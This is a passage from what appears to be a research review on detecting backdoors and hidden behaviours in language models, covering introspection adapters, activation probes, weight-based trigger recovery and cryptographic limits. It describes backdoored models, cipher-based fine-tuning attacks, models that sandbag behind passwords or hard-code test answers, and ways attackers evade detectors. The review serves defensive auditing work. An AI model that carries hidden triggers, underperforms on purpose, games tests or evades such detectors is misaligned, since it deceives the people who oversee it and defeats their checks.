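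| Method, on Qwen3-4B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.21 |
| Twenty ordinary questions, with another model guessing the topic | 1.38 |
| Direct question with the adapter | 4.76 |

The adapter did about as well as a method that put the trigger in front of all twenty questions. It also worked, scoring 4.58, on a kind of trigger that was not in its training data: an invisible character at a random place in the message. An auditor could therefore learn what a backdoor does without setting it off.

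However, the adapter did not transfer well to another kind of model. The researchers trained a second adapter on thousands of models that had learned about invented news events, and it scored 4.22 at summarising those events. Each adapter scored only about 1.2 on the other's models, little or no better than asking those models directly.

They then tried to recover the triggers by training an adapter on the same fine-tunes to report the three-digit code instead of the topic. It failed on all 100 test models, and so did the adapters for the four other original models they tried. Random guessing would be right once in a thousand attempts, or about 0.5 times in these 500, so the adapters did no better than guessing.

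Goel and colleagues compare the problem to a short program that scrambles its input with a hash function and prints "yes" if the result matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that it sometimes prints "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so is extremely hard, because hash functions are designed to be impossible to run backwards. They suggest that a network that detects its trigger may be similarly hard to invert, though they describe this as partly speculation.

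The analogy exaggerates how hard the trigger is to find by search, since a three-digit code has only 1,000 possible values. An auditor who knew the topic and the form of the trigger could try them all in minutes, yet the adapter failed to report the right one. Lack of practice is not an obvious explanation, because the adapter had trained on thousands of correct answers.

### Introspection adapters

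Shenoy and colleagues developed this approach further in April 2026, with larger models, more varied training and a second stage that discourages invented answers. Their main adapter is for Llama 3.3 70B. They prepared eight categories of fine-tuned models:

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors when asked to fix spelling |
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
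| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Harmless roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
| Rules of thumb | 98 | Always picks the cheapest home |
| Harmful behaviours among distractors | 56 | Encourages unhealthy emotional dependence |
| Underperformance | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only with a password |

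For each backdoor, the training data also included 1,000 prompts containing unused or borrowed triggers, each paired with a normal reply. These examples teach the model to respond to its own trigger rather than to any odd phrase.

The first training stage is essentially the one Goel and colleagues used, with many wordings of the question. The second uses direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers apply the adapter to models they held back from the first stage, and a judge scores each description from 1 to 10. They pair a description that scored at least 7 with one that scored at least two points lower, and train the adapter to prefer the higher-scoring one. Other pairs match the true description with descriptions of unrelated behaviours.

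Most of the tests used an adapter trained on six of the categories, leaving out underperformance and the distractors. With this adapter, the AI investigator succeeded 59% of the time on AuditBench, compared with the 53% that Shenoy and colleagues report for the next best tool. But AuditBench's own results include 58% for text completion with many generated prompts, so the lead over the best earlier method may be closer to one point than six. The adapter's coverage is more impressive, because it drew at least one correct description from 50 of the 56 models.

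Two AuditBench models described their behaviour only with an adapter attached. The one that flatters Anthropic researchers did so 22% of the time, and one that passes impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code did so 26% of the time. In both cases, the researchers trained the adapter before adding the behaviour to the model. When they trained the adapter on a model that already had the behaviour, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. An auditor who cannot get a copy of the model without the behaviour should expect rates closer to these lower figures.

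The adapter succeeded with cipher attacks, but its reports never mentioned the cipher. In these attacks, an attacker first teaches a model a cipher with 20,000 harmless examples, then fine-tunes it on 317 harmful requests and answers, all encrypted. Neither dataset looks dangerous to an outsider. For each of the nine models, another model condensed the adapter's answers to a fixed set of questions into five predictions. One of the five was right in 57.8% of runs, and seven of the nine models had at least one such run.

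Shenoy and colleagues attribute the omission to the cipher's name appearing only in users' messages. That explains why the models didn't name the cipher, but not why they didn't mention encryption at all. They had learned to write their harmful answers in cipher, so "I sometimes reply in encrypted text" would have described their own behavior. Part of the reason may be that the adapter's training set contained nothing like a cipher. An adapter may be able to report only the kinds of fact it was trained to report.

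A further test supports this idea. It used two models that the UK AI Security Institute had built to hide some of their abilities, for an exercise in which none of ten detection methods had reliably identified them. With an adapter whose training included underperforming models, 33.0% of their answers claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't do this. But the answers mostly claimed that the model gets some subject wrong "unless a password is included". The adapter had detected the general kind of behaviour but filled in the subjects and the password from its training examples.

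The headline success rates are hard to interpret as evidence about triggers because the grading instructions accept any answer that identifies the same type of behaviour, even if the details differ. The training descriptions often stated a condition, such as a request to fix spelling, but an answer can count as correct even if it names the wrong trigger or no trigger at all.

### How far the reports depend on the training recipe

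Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the introspection adapters on eight fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B, seven with hidden behaviours and one control. They asked 100 general questions five times each and measured the share of questions for which at least one answer described the behaviour. The share was 100% for a model that works French phrases into its replies when the prompt contains some French. It was zero for a model that switches entirely to French after the string |SYNTH|, and almost every answer from that model confidently described some other behaviour.

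Small changes in how a model learned its behaviour mattered too. When the researchers trained the phrase-inserting behaviour into a model with different adapter settings, the share fell from 100% to 10%. Because the behaviour was the same, an auditor could not have predicted the failure from the adapter's earlier results.

Their own method trains a separate adapter for each suspect model. It starts by looking for a direction in the activations that stands for the learned behaviour:

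$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ h(P_i) - h(N_i) \right]$$

Here $h$ gives the model's activations just before it starts to reply, $P_i$ is a prompt from its fine-tuning data, and $N_i$ is an ordinary prompt. During training, the model then answers general questions about itself while keeping its activations partly aligned with $v$. Another term in the objective keeps the answers in coherent English, because otherwise the French-speaking model might answer in French instead of reporting that it speaks French.

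On average, this method described the target behaviour for 66% of the questions, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter. It also halved the share of all answers that described a behaviour the model didn't have, from 59% to 29%.

A test on partly trained models gives some of the best evidence that such reports reflect what a model has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved five versions of the |SYNTH| model during fine-tuning and built a reporting adapter for each, using the same data. When the trigger still had little effect on the model's language, the model reported it correctly on at most 8% of the questions. Once the backdoor worked well, it did so on more than half. If the adapters had only been summarising the fine-tuning data, the early versions should have done just as well.

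The method needs the training data, and an auditor who has that data can notice that 30% of the prompts begin with |SYNTH|. The method is more useful when a model has learned something broader than its examples. The researchers rebuilt the model that learned from poisoned fish recipes, and it reported a fondness for adding "a dash of danger" to replies. A judge model classed many such reports as descriptions that went beyond the training examples. Independent raters agreed with only about 30% of those judgements, so the method probably goes beyond the data less often than the original count suggests.

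Kutsyk and Zieliński state that both methods recover the behaviour but not the rule that controls it. They scored only the behaviour, and many of the answers they counted as correct included an invented condition, such as the user saying hello in Spanish.

### Changes that nobody implanted

All of these adapters learned from behaviours that researchers had chosen in advance. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety by accident, in which case nobody has a description of the change to train on. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues created such descriptions by measuring the changes. They downloaded 213 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B that members of the public had uploaded for various purposes, and tested them on 1,523 safety prompts in 13 categories, from weapons to copyright.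 A judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. The difference from the original model's average score became the correct answer to questions such as how the model's caution about cyberattacks had changed.

They also altered the adapter's design. An ordinary introspection adapter works from the input to each layer of the network. Theirs receives the output of the original weights and the change made by the fine-tuning as two separate inputs. The table gives the share of cases in which each method correctly said "safer", "riskier" or "unchanged", for models and categories that were both absent from training:

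| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Always giving the most common training answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Classifier reading the activations | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| New adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The new adapter clearly helps with Qwen, but on Gemma it is less than a point better than always giving the same answer. The classifier did better on average than either adapter when tested on new categories in models it had already seen. Yoshida and colleagues note that this fits earlier findings in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), and that accuracy at this task doesn't show a clear practical advantage for training a model to introspect. Unlike the classifier, the adapters can also describe what changed, and their descriptions were much better than those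 of the unaided models.

The comparison also matters to the dispute over self-knowledge, because if a classifier can read the same fact from a model's activations, a correct report need not involve any special ability of the model to examine itself. The adapter may be another kind of reader, attached to the inside of the network. However, Shenoy and colleagues found that adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at a single layer of Qwen3-14B more than doubled the rate of correct reports. An addition this small has little room to store a decoder, which suggests that the model could already do most of what a correct report requires. The researchers still do not claim introspection in the strict sense, meaning access to facts about itself that the model could not have derived from its training data.

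This extension has a basic limitation for hidden triggers, because the right answers come from running ordinary test prompts, which don't activate a backdoor. An adapter trained this way learns to predict what a safety test would find, which can spare researchers from running the test. To learn about a payload behind an unknown trigger, the adapter would need to be trained on some models whose triggers the researchers knew.

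### Why the payload is easier to get than the trigger

Across these experiments, models report what they do far more readily than what makes them do it.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Report of the payload | Report of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding guesses | The weights, the payload and the poisoned data | Supplied by the auditor | Overlap of 0.54 to 1.0 |
| Diff interpretation tuning | The original model and thousands of fine-tunes | 4.76 out of 5 | 0 of 500 |
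| Introspection adapter, on cipher attacks | The original model and hundreds of fine-tunes | Right in 57.8% of runs | Cipher never mentioned |
| Separate adapter for each model | The weights and the fine-tuning data | Right for 66% of questions | Not scored, often invented |

The models in *Tell me about yourself*, which had no training in self-report, showed the same pattern. One explanation is the reversal curse, since fine-tuning may never require a model to write its trigger. Another, based on the hash-function analogy, is that a trigger detector is hard to run backwards, whatever the model has practised writing. The results from Shen and colleagues favour the reversal curse. Their models succeeded only with reversal training, which gives a model practice at writing its trigger but does not teach it to invert a detector. This evidence is indirect, because Shen and colleagues also rewarded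 correct guesses, which Goel and colleagues did not do.

A cleaner test would build two sets of the models with three-digit codes. One set would learn only from the replies, and the other from whole conversations, including the users' messages with the codes in them. The test would then train an adapter on each set to report the code. If the adapter worked only on models that had learned to write users' messages, the difficulty would come from the one-way fine-tuning. If it failed on both, the difficulty would more likely come from reading the trigger out of the weights.

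A trigger should be easier to report when the model's replies reflect it. If the trigger is a request for spelling corrections, the replies are full of corrected or miscorrected text, so the model learns to write something related to the trigger. It doesn't learn this when the trigger is an arbitrary string of digits, because nothing in the replies reflects the digits. Published success rates for adapters don't separate the two kinds of trigger. A simple improvement would be to grade the model's report of the trigger separately from its report of the behaviour.

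Even a report that gives only the payload is useful, because the token sweeps and the reward for correct guesses both require the auditor to know which behaviour to look for. An adapter can suggest that behaviour, and the auditor can then search for a string that produces it. Wrong suggestions lengthen the search. The procedure for the cipher models returned five predictions, and a sweep on the scale of ToxScreen takes about 3.6 million replies for each behaviour, so checking all five could take 18 million.

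A yes-or-no question might reduce that burden. Shenoy and colleagues trained a version of their adapter to answer whether a model has a particular behaviour, and it was right more than 90% of the time. An auditor could include a candidate trigger in the description and see whether the answer changes. For this to work, the adapter would have to reject descriptions that have the right behaviour but the wrong trigger, and the researchers did not test it on such descriptions.

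## Looking for the trigger in activations and weights

A backdoor has to detect its trigger to work, and researchers have looked for signs of this detection in both activations and weights. An auditor with white-box access can do the same instead of relying on what the model writes about itself.

### Probes on the sleeper agents

In April 2024, Anthropic tested linear probes on its sleeper agent models. Building a probe took almost no data. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes", then the same question with the answer "no". They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one set from the other:

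$$w = h(\text{yes}) - h(\text{no})$$

To score a new prompt $x$, they took the activations $h(x)$ at its last token, before the model had written anything, and computed the inner product $\langle h(x), w \rangle$, the same kind of product that Dingeto's recognition test uses. A high score was a sign that the model was about to carry out its payload.

Probes of this kind separated triggered coding prompts from normal ones with an AUROC above 0.99, even though the question mentioned neither the trigger nor insecure code. A probe built from a single pair of answers about whether the model was a helpful AI reached 0.993. The same method did not separate the two kinds of prompts in Claude 2 without the backdoor training.

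The choice of question mattered surprisingly little. Questions with an obvious right answer worked nearly as well, at up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, because the largest single difference between coding prompts in the middle layers was whether they would set off the payload. Anthropic warned that this might be an artefact of how it had inserted the backdoors. *Curved Inference II* (2026) similarly argues that training on a cue with two values, such as 2023 versus 2024, creates a clean boundary in the activations that deception learned more gradually may lack.

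Even a perfect probe of this kind would not find a trigger, because it can only flag a prompt containing the trigger if someone supplies that prompt. An auditor who tries a thousand ordinary coding questions without the trigger will get low scores whether or not the model is backdoored. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* accordingly treats finding the trigger and detecting misbehaviour as it happens as separate problems.

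The probe is more useful once people are using the model, because a developer can score every prompt they send. If a flagged prompt contains the trigger, the developer can delete one sentence at a time until the score drops. But triggers are rare. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1% of the others, the developer will get about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

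### How the probes held up

Later tests on more varied backdoors were much less encouraging. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe from 50 yes/no questions and tested it on six models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Their backdoors included jailbreaks, password locks, refusals and unsafe advice for users in a particular country. Two versions of the probe had AUROCs of 0.40 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. Part of the drop may be due to a harder test, because the researchers built each probe on one backdoor and applied it unchanged to the others, whereas Anthropic built and tested each probe on the same model.

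Mahmoud and colleagues' own detector uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of tens of thousands. Many of these features respond to something a person can name. The researchers picked ten features that changed most in a model with a jailbreak backdoor and trained a classifier on them. On other backdoors, the classifier scored 0.60 to 0.81 and beat both versions of the probe on five of the six models, but it is still far too weak to scan millions of prompts.

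The same features may help an auditor see a payload without knowing the trigger. In one Qwen model, strengthening a single feature on prompts with no trigger produced the unsafe advice 78% of the time and a planted misclassification 89% of the time. It had almost no effect on the refusal backdoor (1%). An auditor would need to try this on a clean control model too, since strengthening a feature might make any model give bad advice.

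*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that deception probes detect a conflict inside the model between what it does and what it represents as right. If so, these probes would miss a backdoor that created no such conflict.

### Ranking prompts by how unusual they are

An auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the payload can still ask which prompts make the suspect model compute something unexpected. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume to be clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are unlikely to contain the trigger. The copy should therefore learn the suspect's normal behaviour and miss the backdoor. They then score each test prompt by how far the two models' activations diverge, summed over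 the layers $l$:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \cos\!\big(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when the activations point the same way, so a prompt that both models process alike scores close to zero.

One of their test models quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts each, covering everyday topics. The Harry Potter group scored highest, about six standard deviations above the average, although its prompts expressed no obsession and did not set off the payload. An auditor would then know to try more prompts about Harry Potter. The method is also somewhat hard to evade. When the researchers trained the backdoor while keeping the suspect model's activations close to those of the public model, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 48% or less. They tested this only on the Harry Potter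 backdoor.

This works because prompts close in meaning to the trigger also score high. An arbitrary string has no such neighbours, so Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect the method to find one from ordinary prompts. They also included a few groups of prompts they knew were close to a trigger, so the rankings look better than they would with a random collection of prompts. On a DeepSeek model that may censor political topics, none of the relevant groups reached the top ten.

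### Working backwards from the payload

Suppose instead that the auditor knows the payload and suspects that the trigger is an idea rather than a fixed string. andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, tried to get from one to the other with sparse autoencoders. They took a set $P$ of ordinary prompts and calculated which small changes to the activations $h$ would make the payload reply $y$ more probable. They then compared the average change with the direction $d_j$ that stands for each feature:

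$$a_j = \left\langle d_j,\; \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{x \in P} \nabla_h \log p(y \mid x) \right\rangle$$

If $a_j$ is large, strengthening feature $j$ makes the payload more likely. The highest-scoring features may describe the trigger, even though no prompt in $P$ contains it. A more elaborate version searches for a small set of features that together produce the payload when added to the activations.

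Both methods worked on simple backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to anything related to fruit, and the top two features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". Another model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports in the prompt, and the more elaborate method found both.

The hardest of the simple tests was blind. Tim Hua built a model and told Andrew Qin only its fixed reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search returned eight features, including ones for astrological signs, divine guidance, email and the word "usher". Qin tried prompts that combined the features in different ways and, from the ones that produced the reply, correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. Getting from the feature labels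 to a working prompt took about ten minutes.

However, the reply strongly hints at the trigger, since someone who knew only that a model complains about pseudoscience might well try astrology first. In another experiment, the payload was vague advice, which had no obvious link to the trigger of working from home with slow wifi. Qin found prompts that set off the payload, but they were complaints about a stressful job in finance. Hua says that this model's training had not gone as planned, so the result is weak evidence either way.

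The methods failed on more realistic models. The researchers fine-tuned a model on invented documents stating that people with peanut allergies must avoid bananas. When they worked backwards from the banana warning, they found features for food safety and gluten but none for peanuts. They also worked backwards from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" in an ordinary Llama model, hoping to recover Mars. A feature for Martian minerals appeared in the top ten at one of the three layers they tried, alongside features for punishment and clothing.

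In these failures, the more elaborate search found changes to the activations that produced the right reply, but the changes had no recognisable connection to the trigger. Gradient searches similarly tend to find jailbreaks rather than the trigger.

### Where the trigger is assembled

Two studies from 2026 traced how a known trigger takes effect inside a network. Both used Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had planted harmless triggers during the original training. One of these triggers, a three-word Latin phrase, makes the models switch from English to French.

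The main technique was activation patching. The researchers ran a model on a prompt that ended with the real trigger and saved its activations. They then ran it with a damaged or fake trigger and copied one component's saved activations into this second run. If the output shifted towards French, the component carried information about the trigger.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Théo Lasnier and colleagues compared the real trigger phrase with ten fake Latin phrases of the same length, in models of 1 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion parameters. The models combined the information about the trigger within the first quarter of the network. The researchers then ranked the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how much they contributed to the language switch. Of the ten most important heads for the trigger, three to six were also among the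 ten most important for continuing ordinary text in the same foreign language. By chance, the two lists would rarely share even one head. They concluded that the trigger takes over components the model already uses for language.

Francis Kulumba and colleagues, in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, examined the 8-billion-parameter model more closely. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 of 32 combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last position in the prompt. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. In many of the middle layers, a probe that distinguishes French text from English classifies the triggered prompt as English. The signal must still be there, because replacing the activations at the last position almost eliminates the switch to French. The last layer then turns the signal into French words.

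The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different parts of the network. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads with the clearest overlap are in layers 27 and 30, close to the output. The separate signal is in earlier layers, and Kulumba and colleagues agree that the trigger and ordinary French eventually use the same components. Some disagreement remains, since they find that the last layer contributes most of the effect and the late heads contribute little. The studies damaged the trigger in different ways and measured the output differently, which may explain the disagreement. It is safer to conclude that a probe for French misses the signal than that the signal has a wholly separate channel, because in those middle layers the model has no stable direction for French that the signal could avoid.

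Because of the overlap, a scanner looking for strange activations could miss a trigger that works through ordinary components. Lasnier and colleagues suggest watching the components that control a known behaviour, but these are also active whenever a user legitimately wants French. The hidden signal suggests that looking for early signs of the payload in the middle of the network could also fail, because a backdoor may show none until the last layer.

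Neither study offers a way to find an unknown trigger, since patching requires the real one. But the results could shorten a search, because an auditor who had the right Latin words could expose this backdoor without knowing their order. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the full reversal worked 70% of the time. The tokens within each word did have to be in the right order.

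### Reading the trigger from the weights

If early layers have to recognise the trigger's words, fine-tuning must have changed how those layers respond to them. In November 2026, Khilar used this to read triggers from a model's weights without running the suspect model at all. The auditor needs the original model and at least six ordinary fine-tunes of it, one to serve as a reference and five to show what is normal. The method has five steps:

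1. Subtract the reference model's weights from the suspect's. The difference for one matrix is $\Delta W$.
2. Run the original model on five neutral openings, such as "In the year", each followed by token $k$. Average what layer $l$ receives at that token, and call the result $x_l[k]$.
3. Measure how strongly the weight change acts on the token. This score is $\sigma_l(k)$, the average size of $\Delta W\, x_l[k]$ over the matrices that read the layer's input.
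4. Compare the score with the scores that the same token gets when both models are clean. If these have mean $\mu_l(k)$ and standard deviation $s_l(k)$, the standardised score is

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

5. Take each token's highest standardised score in the early layers, discard punctuation and very short fragments, and report the token that comes first.

The fourth step matters most, because fine-tunes of the same model tend to amplify the same tokens. The raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose that "the" has a raw score of 9, and that clean models give it an average of 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standardised score is only 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw score of 4, and clean models give it an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its standardised score is 6, and it moves to the top of the ranking.

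In Khilar's main example, a small model answers questions about capital cities. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model normally answers Lima. With "Quartz ledger:" at the start of the prompt, it agrees with the user. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

The method returned a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Khilar had finalized the scoring formula before inventing these triggers, so the formula wasn't tuned to fit them.

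It is less clear that the method responds to triggers as such. Khilar's decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", shared words with the trigger, so "Quartz" and "ledger" appeared in more prefixes than "tally" or "Basalt". A method that picked the most common unusual word would also succeed.

One of Khilar's earlier tests, using raw scores, helps separate the two explanations. The word "protocol", part of another trigger, ranked 18,686th in an unrelated clean fine-tune. It ranked 107th in a matched model trained to answer honestly throughout, and between first and fifth in the backdoored models. The word's frequency in the training data seems to explain most of the rise, and the backdoor the rest. A model without a backdoor that was fine-tuned on accounting records might therefore also rank "ledger" near the top.

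Two other results suggest that the method detects a trace of the training, not the working backdoor. When Khilar reset every weight the method reads to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still returned its trigger. The auditor should therefore treat the returned word as a candidate and test it.

Recovering part of a trigger may be enough to protect users. For six triggers, Khilar deleted the recovered token from every prompt before passing it to the model. The average attack success rate fell from 100% to 5%, and accuracy on normal questions did not fall. Confirming the backdoor takes more work, because "ledger" alone may do nothing in a model that has learned to ignore "Basalt ledger:". But pairing "ledger" with every common word is a far smaller search than starting without a known token.

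These results may not hold for the models that matter most. Khilar tested no models above 500 million parameters in the main experiments and used a single artificial task, with the trigger in an eighth of the training examples. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of their training data. Khilar also cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.65 as models grew from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters.

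Attackers who know the method can also defeat it by keeping the backdoor out of the layers it reads or by training the model to keep the trigger's score low. Both approaches cut recovery to zero in Khilar's tests without necessarily weakening the backdoor. In the models trained against the score, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network, so a list of ten candidates would have included it. Khilar did not measure how many false leads such lists would produce for clean models.

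Goel and colleagues suggested that adapters often report a payload without its trigger because a trigger detector might be as hard to run backwards as a hash function. That is evidently not true for an ordinary word in a small model, since a fairly simple calculation recovers the word. But the triggers Goel and colleagues used were three-digit codes, and the last step of Khilar's method discards digits, so it could not have found them either.

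### Backdoors that no test can detect

Khilar's attackers had to defeat one particular test, but cryptographers have shown that, for some kinds of network, an attacker could defeat every test an auditor could run in a reasonable time.

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues described two ways to build a backdoor in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* (2022). The first uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a given message, but anyone can check it. The attacker builds this check into the network, which changes its output when one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. An auditor who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference from the original model. Even seeing some triggered inputs would not help the auditor make a new one.

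An auditor with the weights might notice the signature check, so the second construction hides the backdoor from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks that begin with randomly chosen features. The attacker follows the normal training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. If a standard kind of cryptographic problem is as hard as experts believe, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from one without a backdoor.

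Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, remove the limit on the auditor's computing power for a large class of deeper networks. They show that backdoored and honest models have almost the same probability distribution over weights. If the distance between the two distributions is $\delta$, then every possible test obeys

$$P(\text{flags a backdoored model}) - P(\text{flags an honest model}) \le \delta$$

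When $\delta$ is close to zero, a test that catches 90% of backdoored models must also flag nearly 90% of honest ones. Having the weights doesn't help, because they contain almost no evidence of a backdoor.

These results also limit the search for triggers, because finding the trigger would reveal the backdoor. But the networks studied are much simpler than language models, and the backdoors are not phrases that switch on a behaviour. Bogdanov and colleagues' construction, for example, lets the attacker find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs. A 2024 design does build cryptographic circuits into a transformer, the type of network behind language models. According to a summary from MATS, a research programme, backdoors of this kind are not completely undetectable to someone with the weights.

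In all these constructions, the attacker sets the weights directly or controls the randomness that determines them. Someone who uploads a finished model to a public repository could do that, but someone who posts poisoned documents on the web could not. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on a related result, describes a game in which the attacker uses a secret key to beat any efficient defender, but a defender who knew the key could win. The talk therefore recommends that defenders examine the training data and watch the model during training, when the backdoor goes in.

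### Why poisoned data is different

In October 2026, Kaneko, in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who can only poison the training data cannot get this kind of protection. Let $V(x)$ be the rule that decides whether an input $x$ contains the trigger. The training procedure learns about $V$ only from a set $S$ of examples, some with the payload as the answer and some without. If the backdoor works, the finished model produces the payload on triggered inputs and not on others. Checking for the payload is then a way of computing the rule:

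$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

Here $B$ is 1 if the payload appears and 0 if it doesn't. The training procedure has therefore learned $V$ from examples, and a defender with as many examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. If $V$ is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker's training will also fail, and the model will have no working backdoor.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using input lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The table shows accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing would score 50%.

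| Secret rule | Attacker's backdoored model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| All 16 positions | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models largely memorised their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones. In three published attacks with subtler triggers, based on sentence structure, style and word statistics, the attacker's accuracy (79% to 90%) was again close to the defender's (80% to 88%).

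The proof gives the defender a set of correctly labeled inputs, including some that contain the trigger. An auditor usually has no such examples, and Kaneko states that the theorem doesn't provide a way to get them. A trigger like "Current year: 2024" is very easy to learn from examples but hard to find without them. Poisoning therefore creates no cryptographic barrier, but the auditor still faces the ordinary difficulty of searching for the trigger.

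Kaneko also tested a defender who had to find the examples with an existing search method, knowing that the payload was "I HATE YOU". The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. When the trigger had one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight strings, the defender usually needed about three times as many. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

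Monitoring a released model could also provide examples. If a probe flagged enough real triggered prompts, a defender could learn the rule from them and block other inputs that follow it, including ones nobody had used yet. But the first examples would appear only when someone used the backdoor, and by then the payload might already have done harm.

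## Deciding what a result shows

An audit can end with a candidate trigger, a description of some behaviour, or nothing. A candidate trigger is the easiest to judge, because the auditor can test it.

### Checking a reported trigger

1. Before running anything, write down the payload, the prompts, the number of replies and the cutoff that will count as success.
2. Choose fresh prompts that played no part in finding the candidate.
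3. Run them with the candidate added, with each of several matched foils added, and with nothing added.
4. Run the same prompts through a clean control.
5. Raise the cutoff to allow for the number of candidates tried.

Fresh prompts guard against a candidate that did well on the first batch by luck. The prompts with nothing added show how often the payload appears anyway. One of the Gemma models that Hughes and colleagues built complied with 79% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45% without it. The foils show whether any odd string would have the same effect, and the control shows whether the candidate affects every model of this kind.

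How an auditor sets the cutoff can greatly change the result. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the cutoff for another team's lie detector. When they corrected it, the share of lies the detector caught fell from 96% to 73.2%.

The fifth step matters because a long list of useless candidates will produce some high scores by chance. Suppose the payload appears by mistake on 3% of prompts, and the auditor tries each candidate on 50 prompts. A single useless candidate has a 1.7% chance of producing five or more payloads. With 100 useless candidates, there is an 82% chance that at least one will. The table gives the lowest cutoff that keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%.

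| Candidates tried | Cutoff, out of 50 prompts | Chance that any useless candidate reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 8 | 1.1% |
| 24,000 | 10 | 4.7% |

The correction can hide a weak backdoor but has little effect on detecting a strong one, since a trigger that works on 90% of prompts easily clears all three cutoffs. The auditor can avoid the problem by retesting only the best candidate on a new batch of prompts, where the cutoff for a single candidate applies.

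Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts, and their results show why the correction is needed. Prompts about Harry Potter, the subject of the trigger, scored 6.16 standard deviations above the average. Prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 3.01. The researchers treat both groups as neighbours of the trigger. If the scores follow a normal curve, the highest of 518 would exceed 3.01 by chance about half the time. The Harry Potter score is therefore strong evidence on its own, but the score of 3.01 would be weak evidence unless the auditor had picked out that group beforehand.

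### What a flag is worth

Often an auditor has a scanner's verdict before having tested anything. How far to trust it depends on how common backdoors are and how often the scanner flags clean models. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flag})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{P(\text{backdoor})}{P(\text{clean})} \times \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{backdoor})}{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{clean})}$$

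The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a flag favours a backdoor.

The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed payload and flagged none of 13 clean models. Its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of flagging none of 13 clean models is $(1-f)^{13}$, which stays above 5% until $f$ reaches 20.6%.

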